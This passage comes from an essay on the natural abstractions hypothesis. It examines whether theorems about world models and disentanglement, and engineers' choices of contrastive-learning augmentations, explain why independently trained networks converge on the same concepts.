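The proof works by giving the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, suppose a door sometimes sticks. The agent might have to choose between making it open at most 30 times in 100 attempts and making it open more than 30. Varying the number reveals where a competent agent switches goals, which shows roughly how often the door opens.

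Suppose an agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 51 parts. If an action has a 50 per cent chance of leading to some state, the estimate of that chance will be within about 11 percentage points. For a 1 per cent chance, the estimate could be off by about 2 points, so the agent may know nothing about the rare outcome. Longer goals require a more accurate model.

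Two agents that meet these conditions in the same environment must contain approximately the same model of it, whatever their architecture or training. This is a strong kind of convergence that doesn't depend on a pairing rule, but it requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities.

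The theorem gives less support to natural abstractions than it may appear to, because it takes the list of states as given. In the pixel game, a state is a complete board plus the cursor's position, which gives about 2.5 trillion states. A sufficiently general player must contain a model of how its actions change these states, but the theorem doesn't require it to have a concept of the top half. The theorem also shows only that the model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and to less general agents, but having a model of an environment still doesn't identify the environment's natural summaries.

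A theorem about individual features comes closer to the hypothesis. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) consider a learner that uses one representation for many tasks. The answer to each task depends on a weighted sum of a few features, and different tasks use different features. If the learner fits every task while using as few features as possible for each, its representation must consist of the original features, though possibly reordered and rescaled.

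Suppose, for example, that a learner stores the sum and the difference of the earlier gear's speed and temperature. To solve a task that depends only on speed, it has to combine both numbers, whereas it would need only one if it stored speed and temperature separately. A range of tasks can therefore settle whether a learner blends variables in this way, which von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem about augmentations left unresolved for a single pairing rule.

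The theorem has demanding conditions. It assumes infinitely many tasks, with weights that vary enough from one task to another. For every feature, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the other features. In experiments with computer-generated shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues found that a practical version of the method worked well with strongly correlated features, which caused problems for a method based on independent component analysis.

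Nothing in training makes the learner keep a feature that none of its tasks uses, and this is the important limit for the argument from shared design. Lachapelle and colleagues also say that the true representation in their theorem depends partly on what the practitioner "considers as interpretable". Training on the tasks can separate speed from temperature, but only if somebody sets tasks that involve them.

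### Augmentations that score well

Tasks also affect designers, who usually judge an augmentation by its score on a benchmark, or standard test. For example, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, tested augmentations singly and in pairs. It compared them by how accurately a linear classifier could use the network's output to sort images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by category.

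Random cropping combined with colour distortion stood out, and the researchers suspect this is because the distortion removes the colour shortcut. SimCLR's recipe, which later methods copied, was therefore chosen partly for its success at naming what is in photographs.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, explain why such a choice depends on the task. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ the answer that the task requires, and $I$ the mutual information. The best pair of views, $v_1$ and $v_2$, solves

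$$
\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)
$$

Each view should keep everything in the image that helps with the task, and the two views should have as little else in common as possible. For example, two views of a fruit should share its colour if the network judges ripeness, but colour may be a distraction if the network only distinguishes apples from pears.

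To test this, Tian and colleagues made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photograph. They chose which of three properties the paired views shared, then measured how well the network's output worked for three tasks. There were ten kinds of digit and ten kinds of background, so guessing either one would be wrong about 90 per cent of the time.

| What the views share | Errors in naming the digit | Errors in naming the background | Average error in locating the digit |
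|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

The best scheme changes with the task, and no scheme in the table does well at all three tasks. When the views shared everything, the network relied on the background and learned almost nothing about the digit. So a designer who cares about many tasks can't be sure that preserving more properties will serve them.

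The same conflict can arise with real images. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) reports that colour distortion made a network somewhat better at classifying images of auroras, but made its representations worse for clustering and other uses. The researchers left the distortion out. If other engineers with unusual tasks do the same, the popularity of SimCLR's recipe partly reflects how many engineers work on recognising objects.

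Other results support the reply more. Tian and colleagues designed a set of augmentations that raised accuracy on ImageNet, and the resulting network also did well at finding objects in other collections of photographs. On one standard measure it scored 40.6, compared with 39.7 for a network trained on ImageNet's labels. The features that helped on ImageNet were therefore useful beyond it, although both tests concern objects in photographs.

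Tian and colleagues also searched for the best way to split an image's colours into two views, guided by some labelled pictures. Starting from the usual red, green and blue channels, the search raised accuracy from 81.5 to 86.0 per cent. A ready-made split into brightness and colour reached 86.6 per cent without any search. This split resembles another scheme that imitates human colour perception, and they suggest that human colour vision may be close to optimal for this kind of learning. If so, evolution and engineers could have reached similar solutions because they faced similar tasks. But similar accuracy does not show that the search found the same split, and people had chosen the categories that guided the search.

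### Who chooses the tasks

People choose tasks and benchmarks as well as augmentations. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that choosing views plays a similar role to choosing training data and labels. Shared design can therefore still explain agreement when designers are under pressure, but the explanation starts with the choice of benchmark rather than the pairing rule.

Sometimes the tasks come from nature rather than from a designer. *Evolution Is All You Need* (2020) points out that choosing views by Tian and colleagues' principle requires labels and knowledge of the task. For biological data, it proposes using evolution as the augmentation. An engineer could, for example, pair versions of one protein from different species. Natural selection tends to remove mutations that stop a protein from working, so the features these versions share are a guide to what the organisms need. The engineer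 still chooses to pair the versions, but did not set the selection pressures that preserved their similarities.

A defender's best answer to the charge that people choose the tasks is that thousands of unrelated tasks are less likely than one benchmark to reflect a single person's choice. But broad training can make learners agree even if all the tasks come from a narrow part of the world. In an invented example, there are 100 useful latents, each task needs five of them chosen at random, and a learner keeps exactly the latents its own tasks need. In the last two rows, people set only tasks that draw on 30 of the 100 latents.

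| Latents that the tasks can involve | Tasks for each learner | Latents each learner keeps, on average | Latents two learners share, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| All 100 | 50 | 92 | 85 |
| 30 | 10 | 25 | 21 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

With 50 tasks each, the learners agree closely in both cases. They agree sooner when people restrict the tasks, so close agreement isn't a sign that the tasks cover the world well. A researcher who tests the learners only on the 30 familiar latents would never discover that they lack the other 70.

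The argument from breadth is more convincing for abstractions that are useful for almost any goal. A robot that moves through a building needs to track solid objects whether its job is to clean the floor or deliver letters, but it needs a concept of ripeness only if its job involves fruit. An AI that works among people also has to predict people who pursue their own goals, as Ann does when she shares a board with Ben, so it has a reason to learn what they care about even if it doesn't care about the same things. This reason doesn't apply to a network that only matches crops of photographs.

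Researchers could test the reply by training networks with different view schemes on more and more tasks and checking whether the networks become more alike. No two networks should share a task, and some tasks should come from outside object recognition. Landau and Keren question whether anyone can determine what a network's internal states represent without considering a specific task, and they suggest studying what those states do when the network performs one. So researchers should also check whether the networks use a shared abstraction in the same way. For example, they could alter the part of each network that seems to record colour and see whether all the networks start to misjudge whether fruit is ripe.

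## The reply that few augmentations are sensible

Most of the rules an engineer could use to pair photographs would be useless. If the engineer pairs photographs at random, the two views have nothing in common for a network to find. Turning the dog round to face the other way would make a good second view, but nobody can do that by rearranging the pixels of a single photograph. Defenders of the natural abstractions hypothesis can argue that almost every conceivable rule either destroys the signal or is impossible to carry out, so engineers working separately would arrive at nearly the same few.

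According to this reply, people choose the view scheme but have few sensible options. The reply works only if that is true and different engineers find the same schemes sensible.

### A rule for every mixture

Suppose that images differ in only two latents, an object's orientation $u$ and its hue $h$, and that both are real numbers. An augmentation turns the object by a random amount $t$ and shifts its hue by $a$ times as much, where the engineer fixes $a$ in advance:

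$$
(u, h) \to (u + t,\; h + at)
$$

With $a = 2$, an object with orientation 30 and hue 50 might become one with orientation 40 and hue 70. Both numbers have changed, but $h - 2u$ is −10 before and after. The same holds for any $a$, because

$$
(h + at) - a(u + t) = h - au
$$

The theorem about content and style covers this family of rules after a change of coordinates. The derivation is an application of the theorem, not a result that von Kügelgen and colleagues published. Let $c = h - au$ and $s = u$. Anyone who knows $c$ and $s$ can recover $u = s$ and $h = c + as$, so the new coordinates describe each image as completely as the old ones, and just as smoothly. In these coordinates the augmentation becomes

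$$
(c, s) \to (c,\; s + t)
$$

Now $c$ is content and $s$ is style. The theorem's other conditions hold if the original latents have a smooth distribution without gaps and $t$ varies smoothly over a small range around zero. A network with one output that minimises the theorem's loss will then learn $h - au$, up to a relabelling of its scale.

Each value of $a$ makes a different mixture of hue and orientation the content. If $a$ is 0, the network learns hue, and as $a$ grows, the mixture approaches pure orientation. Suppose that orientation and hue are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Then $h - u$ and $h + u$ are also independent, so two engineers who choose $a = 1$ and $a = -1$ will train networks whose outputs carry no information about each other, although their rules differ only in a sign.

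This is the kind of continuum that Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted to exclude when they required the common set of abstractions to be roughly discrete. Orientation and hue are circular, which removes some of the rules. With both measured in full turns, a continuous mixture can stay fixed only if $a$ is rational, but that still leaves infinitely many values. The engineer can also use curves, because for any smooth function $\varphi$, some augmentation preserves $h - \varphi(u)$.

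For a simplified type of learner, *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) starts with the representation someone wants and derives the augmentation that would produce it. The space of possible augmentations is therefore very large, and the reply depends on finding something that excludes most of them.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about ordinary words. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Until that date, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the grue claim implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that past cases support predictions about new ones,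 and asked why "grue" is not.

The mixture $h - 2u$ resembles grue in that it fits the training pairs perfectly and projects badly. When a ripe tomato rolls across a table, its orientation changes but its hue does not, so $h - 2u$ changes. A network that had learned only this mixture would treat the rolling tomato as a series of different things. The parallel isn't exact, because grue and green agree about every emerald so far, whereas $h - 2u$ and $h$ already disagree in training, where the engineer has manufactured evidence that favours the mixture.

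Ordinary augmentations project much better, although not perfectly. In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) trained one network using only crops and left-right flips, and another using only colour changes and blur. They then tested both on real photographs of the same objects from different viewpoints. On a scale where 1 means that the network's response does not change, the first network scored 0.88 and the second 0.64. On photographs of textures under different colours of light, the first scored 0.78 and the second 0.99. Each network responded more consistently than the other to real changes that resembled the artificial ones it had learned to ignore.

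### Ease, simplicity and meaning

Three standards might separate sensible augmentations from the rest. The easiest to apply is whether a program can carry out the augmentation on pixels. This rules out turning the dog around and most curved mixtures, because for those mixtures the program would have to measure the object's orientation to calculate how far to shift the hue. It allows the straight-line mixtures, since image software already rotates pictures and shifts hues, and one more line of code could link the two settings.

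How easy an augmentation is to apply is also a poor guide to what it preserves. In their computer-generated scenes, von Kügelgen and colleagues could turn the object and re-render the scene, or rotate the finished image. Turning the object left its class perfectly readable and its position partly readable, with an R² of 0.53. Rotating the image, which is much easier, reduced the class score to 0.33 and the position score to 0.17.

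Which augmentations are easy also depends on the tools. *Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (2026) describes a method that uses generative models to automatically evolve augmentations for particular tasks. A model that can redraw a photograph could show the dog from behind. But text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures, so the edits they make easy are likely to be ones people have words for.

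A defender might appeal instead to simplicity, but which rule is simpler depends on the language. "Rotate the object" seems simpler than "rotate the object and shift its hue by twice the angle". In a language that describes objects by $u$ and $c$, however, the linked rule changes only $u$, while ordinary rotation is more complicated because it changes $u$ by $t$ and $c$ by $-at$. Similarly, in Goodman's example, a speaker who grows up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the colours, has to mention the date to define "green", just as we have to mention it to define "grue".

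Mathematicians have a partial answer. Let $K_A(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$ in programming language $A$. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant $C$, the same for every $x$, such that

$$
\left|K_A(x) - K_B(x)\right| \le C
$$

For long descriptions, the choice of language hardly matters because $C$ is a negligible part of the total length. But augmentation rules are short. Stating $a$ to one part in a thousand takes about ten bits, and a program that translates between two languages could easily be longer. So this result can't establish that ordinary rotation is simpler.

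The defender's best reason for describing things by orientation and hue is that the world often changes one without the other. Tomatoes roll without changing colour, and a passing cloud changes the colour of the light without turning the tomatoes. How the world changes doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, but it doesn't always favour the familiar variables. As the sun sinks, its angle and colour change together, and how red the light is for a given height of the sun depends partly on how much dust and haze is in the air. A network trained on films of sunsets might do well with a variable that mixes angle and colour.

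In practice, engineers mostly choose augmentations that preserve an image's meaning, so that a dog still looks like a dog. To do this they use what von Kügelgen and colleagues call "human intelligence and domain knowledge". *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) gives the example of a cat that moves from the living room to the bedroom, changes its pose and hides partly under a bed. People still recognize it as the same cat, and augmentations imitate such changes from a single picture. The paper also points out that the resulting robustness depends on choosing in advance what to ignore, which causes trouble when an object's appearance is itself meaningful.

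Requiring augmentations to preserve meaning would narrow the range of schemes considerably, but a defender of natural abstractions can't rely on that requirement, because the hypothesis is supposed to explain why learners arrive at concepts like "dog". If engineers keep only the rules under which a dog remains a dog, they have already used the concept to choose the training. *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning* (Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats the choice of transformations as a weak form of supervision. Ease and simplicity can be defined without human concepts, so in principle they avoid this circularity. In practice it returns, because ease depends on image software and simplicity on a descriptive language, and people built both around what they see.

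Augmentations don't even have to preserve meaning to give good results. *Feature Dropout* (2022) examines augmentations that a neural network had learned to produce, some of which altered the shapes, digits or letters that had to be identified in later tasks. When one representation had to serve several tasks, these augmentations worked better than expert designs surprisingly often. The proposed explanation is that a prominent feature can stop a network from learning others, so destroying it some of the time helps the network learn them. The earlier finding that large-scale training works with few hand-made distortions also suggests that more schemes are workable than are commonly used.

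### Sensible rules that conflict

Engineers who all want augmentations to preserve an image's meaning may still disagree about which ones do, because what an image means depends on what someone wants to know about it. Colour distracts someone identifying models of car, which come in many paints, but it helps to identify birds and flowers. Orientation can matter less for flowers than for cars. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that a rotated flower can look much like the original, unlike a rotated car.

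They measured the effect of a wrong choice by adding rotations to the training of MoCo, a contrastive method. They then used a simple classifier to predict, from the network's output, which of four orientations a photograph was in. Adding rotations lowered the classifier's accuracy from 61.1 to 43.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Accuracy at naming objects from 100 categories also fell slightly, from 81.0 to 79.4 per cent.

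Ericsson and Gouk compared their two specialised networks with one that used the default recipe of crops, flips, colour changes and blur. All three had the same architecture, loss and training photographs. The scores below are the share of correct answers for objects and flowers, and R² values for body pose and facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes.

| Augmentations in training | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Flowers | Facial landmarks (300W) | Body pose |
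|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default recipe | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Crops and flips only | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Colour changes and blur only | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Outputs of the first three combined | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The network trained to ignore colour was no better at recognising flowers than an untrained one, yet it was the best single network at finding facial landmarks. An engineer who works on faces and one who works on flowers could each test augmentations carefully and reach opposite conclusions about whether a network should ignore colour. The default recipe works best for objects and flowers, as expected from its origins in object recognition.

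These conflicts affect how easily information can be extracted from a network more than whether the network contains it. On the computer-generated scenes from the earlier experiments, a flexible predictor could still recover the background's hue from the same colour-ignoring network with an R² of 0.88. The network had lost much more information about the spotlight's hue, which the predictor recovered with an R² of 0.22, compared with 0.91 from the network trained on crops and flips.

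Combining the networks recovers most of what each one lost, so perhaps engineers needn't choose. Xiao and colleagues designed a single network that does this with several sets of outputs. One set ignores every augmentation, and each of the others stays sensitive to one. On a collection of 1,010 species, accuracy rose from 36.2 per cent for ordinary MoCo to 46.1 per cent when the new network learned from colour changes and rotations and the classifier used all its outputs. Much of the gain came from the extra augmentations and the larger output. When both methods had the same three augmentations and a similar set of outputs, accuracy rose from 43.4 to 45.9 per cent. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies a similar approach to music, where a network that ignores changes of pitch, for example, would lose information about the key.

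This helps the defender, because engineers with different aims could all train networks that keep colour, orientation and the rest. Their networks would have more in common than networks made for one purpose, but the engineers would still have to agree on which changes to track.

Handwritten digits show how much can depend on the particular combination. Turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, so a full range of rotations is harmless for most digits but can make those two indistinguishable. Bendidi and colleagues did not test this case separately, but they trained the same type of network on digits with two sets of augmentations. With one set, which combined padding, colour inversion, rotation and crops, a classifier correctly identified 99.6 per cent of the digits. Confusing 6 with 9 would have lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, so the rotations in that set can't have erased the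 difference.

The other set used vertical flips, rotations, crops and randomly erased patches. Accuracy fell to 62.1 per cent. The network's output still fell into fairly distinct groups, but the groups reflected the thickness and flow of the handwriting. Someone who wanted to identify writers rather than digits might prefer this set.

Left-right flips cause a similar conflict in medicine. A flipped photo of a dog still shows a normal-looking dog. But the heart normally lies towards the patient's left, so flipping a chest X-ray imitates a rare condition in which it lies on the right. An engineer looking for broken ribs might accept flips that an engineer looking for abnormal anatomy could not.

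### Newer evidence from scientific images

Recent work suggests that the usual augmentations don't transfer well to medical images. *Stronger is not better* (Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo, 2025) found that existing strong augmentations do not always improve contrastive learning for outlining structures in medical images, and that some other augmentations do better. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) reports that the effect of a single augmentation varies substantially between parts of the body, and even between similar tasks on one collection of images.

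Kazimi and Sandfeld (2026), in *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging*, propose a standard based on the measuring instrument. They accept a transformation if applying it to the sample before measurement has the same effect as applying it to the image afterwards. They also accept changes that the instrument can cause, such as detector noise. This standard is less circular than requiring a transformation to preserve meaning, because a physicist can check it without asking what the image looks like.

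In one test, networks had to work out a crystal's orientation from the pattern it makes in an electron beam. Flipping the image "silently relabels a crystal orientation", so the physics-based scheme leaves flips out. With DINOv2, the average error fell from 9.85 degrees under a recipe for ordinary photographs to 5.60 degrees under the physics-based scheme. The masked autoencoder, which doesn't match views, had an error of less than 2 degrees with either scheme.

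The results for electron microscope images are harder to interpret. After further training on labelled images, DINOv2's accuracy rose from 66.70 to 76.67 per cent with the core of the physics-based scheme. But adding only random changes of brightness and contrast to the ordinary recipe gave 77.32 per cent, so the rest of the physics-based scheme may not have contributed much. Adding vertical flips to the ordinary recipe gave only 31.32 per cent, far below the 66.59 per cent of a network with no pretraining, so the flips seem to have done more general damage to the training than hiding one property. When the researchers left the pretrained DINOv2 networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their output, the two schemes scored the same, at about 43 per cent.

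An augmentation can also help in one recipe and hurt in another. Kazimi and Sandfeld found that adding quarter-turn rotations lowered accuracy to 57.75 per cent with the ordinary recipe and raised it to 80.36 per cent with the physics-based one. Two engineers who started from different recipes could therefore make the same sensible change and draw opposite lessons from it.

The physics-based scheme for microscope images keeps three of the five augmentations in their ordinary recipe: crops, blur and changes of intensity. It drops flips and solarisation, which inverts the brightest tones. This is some evidence that people who apply different standards will keep many of the same rules. But the procedure starts from the usual list for photographs and removes what fails, so the three were not rediscovered independently. Different augmentations can also work better for cells. Bendidi and colleagues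 found that replacing slight crops with strong rotations raised a score for separating drug-treated cells from untreated ones from 0.19 to 0.37.

### World, perception and habit

The world itself partly explains why few augmentations are sensible. Any animal or robot that moves among solid objects sees them at different distances, partly hidden and in changing light. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) describes augmentation as an engineered substitute for the changes that movement and shifts of gaze produce. On that view, crops and changes of brightness would make sense to a wide variety of designers, including some with no human concepts. The paper also predicts that learners will ignore the changes they have experienced, rather than follow "a universal object prior". A learner that has experienced only crystals in an electron beam should therefore ignore a different set of changes.

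Human perception further narrows the choice of augmentations. Ordinary image files store three colour values for each pixel because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. Many birds have four, and a bird that designed colour distortions would presumably vary ultraviolet as well. The bird would still have a reason to ignore changes in lighting, so perception affects the details of this augmentation more than the reason to use it.

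Habit probably accounts for much of the rest. Ericsson and Gouk describe a "rough consensus" on the default recipe, and Kazimi and Sandfeld complain that scientists transfer it to new instruments "unexamined". Goodman's solution to his own riddle uses habit as a justification. He thought that people are entitled to prefer "green" to "grue" because they have long used "green" to make successful predictions. The default recipe also has a good record, but mostly with photographs of objects, so that record offers little guidance about crystals or cells.

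The reply is therefore strongest for networks that recognise everyday objects. Competent engineers building them would probably settle on something like crops and lighting changes even if they worked independently, so agreement between their networks would owe something to how objects and light behave, not just to convention. But engineers have in fact read each other's papers, so their nearly unanimous choice of augmentations is weak evidence about what independent designers would do.

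The narrow range of sensible augmentations explains much less when designers have different aims, because engineers who study flowers, faces and crystals have good reasons to ignore different things. It also can't explain why language models agree with vision models.
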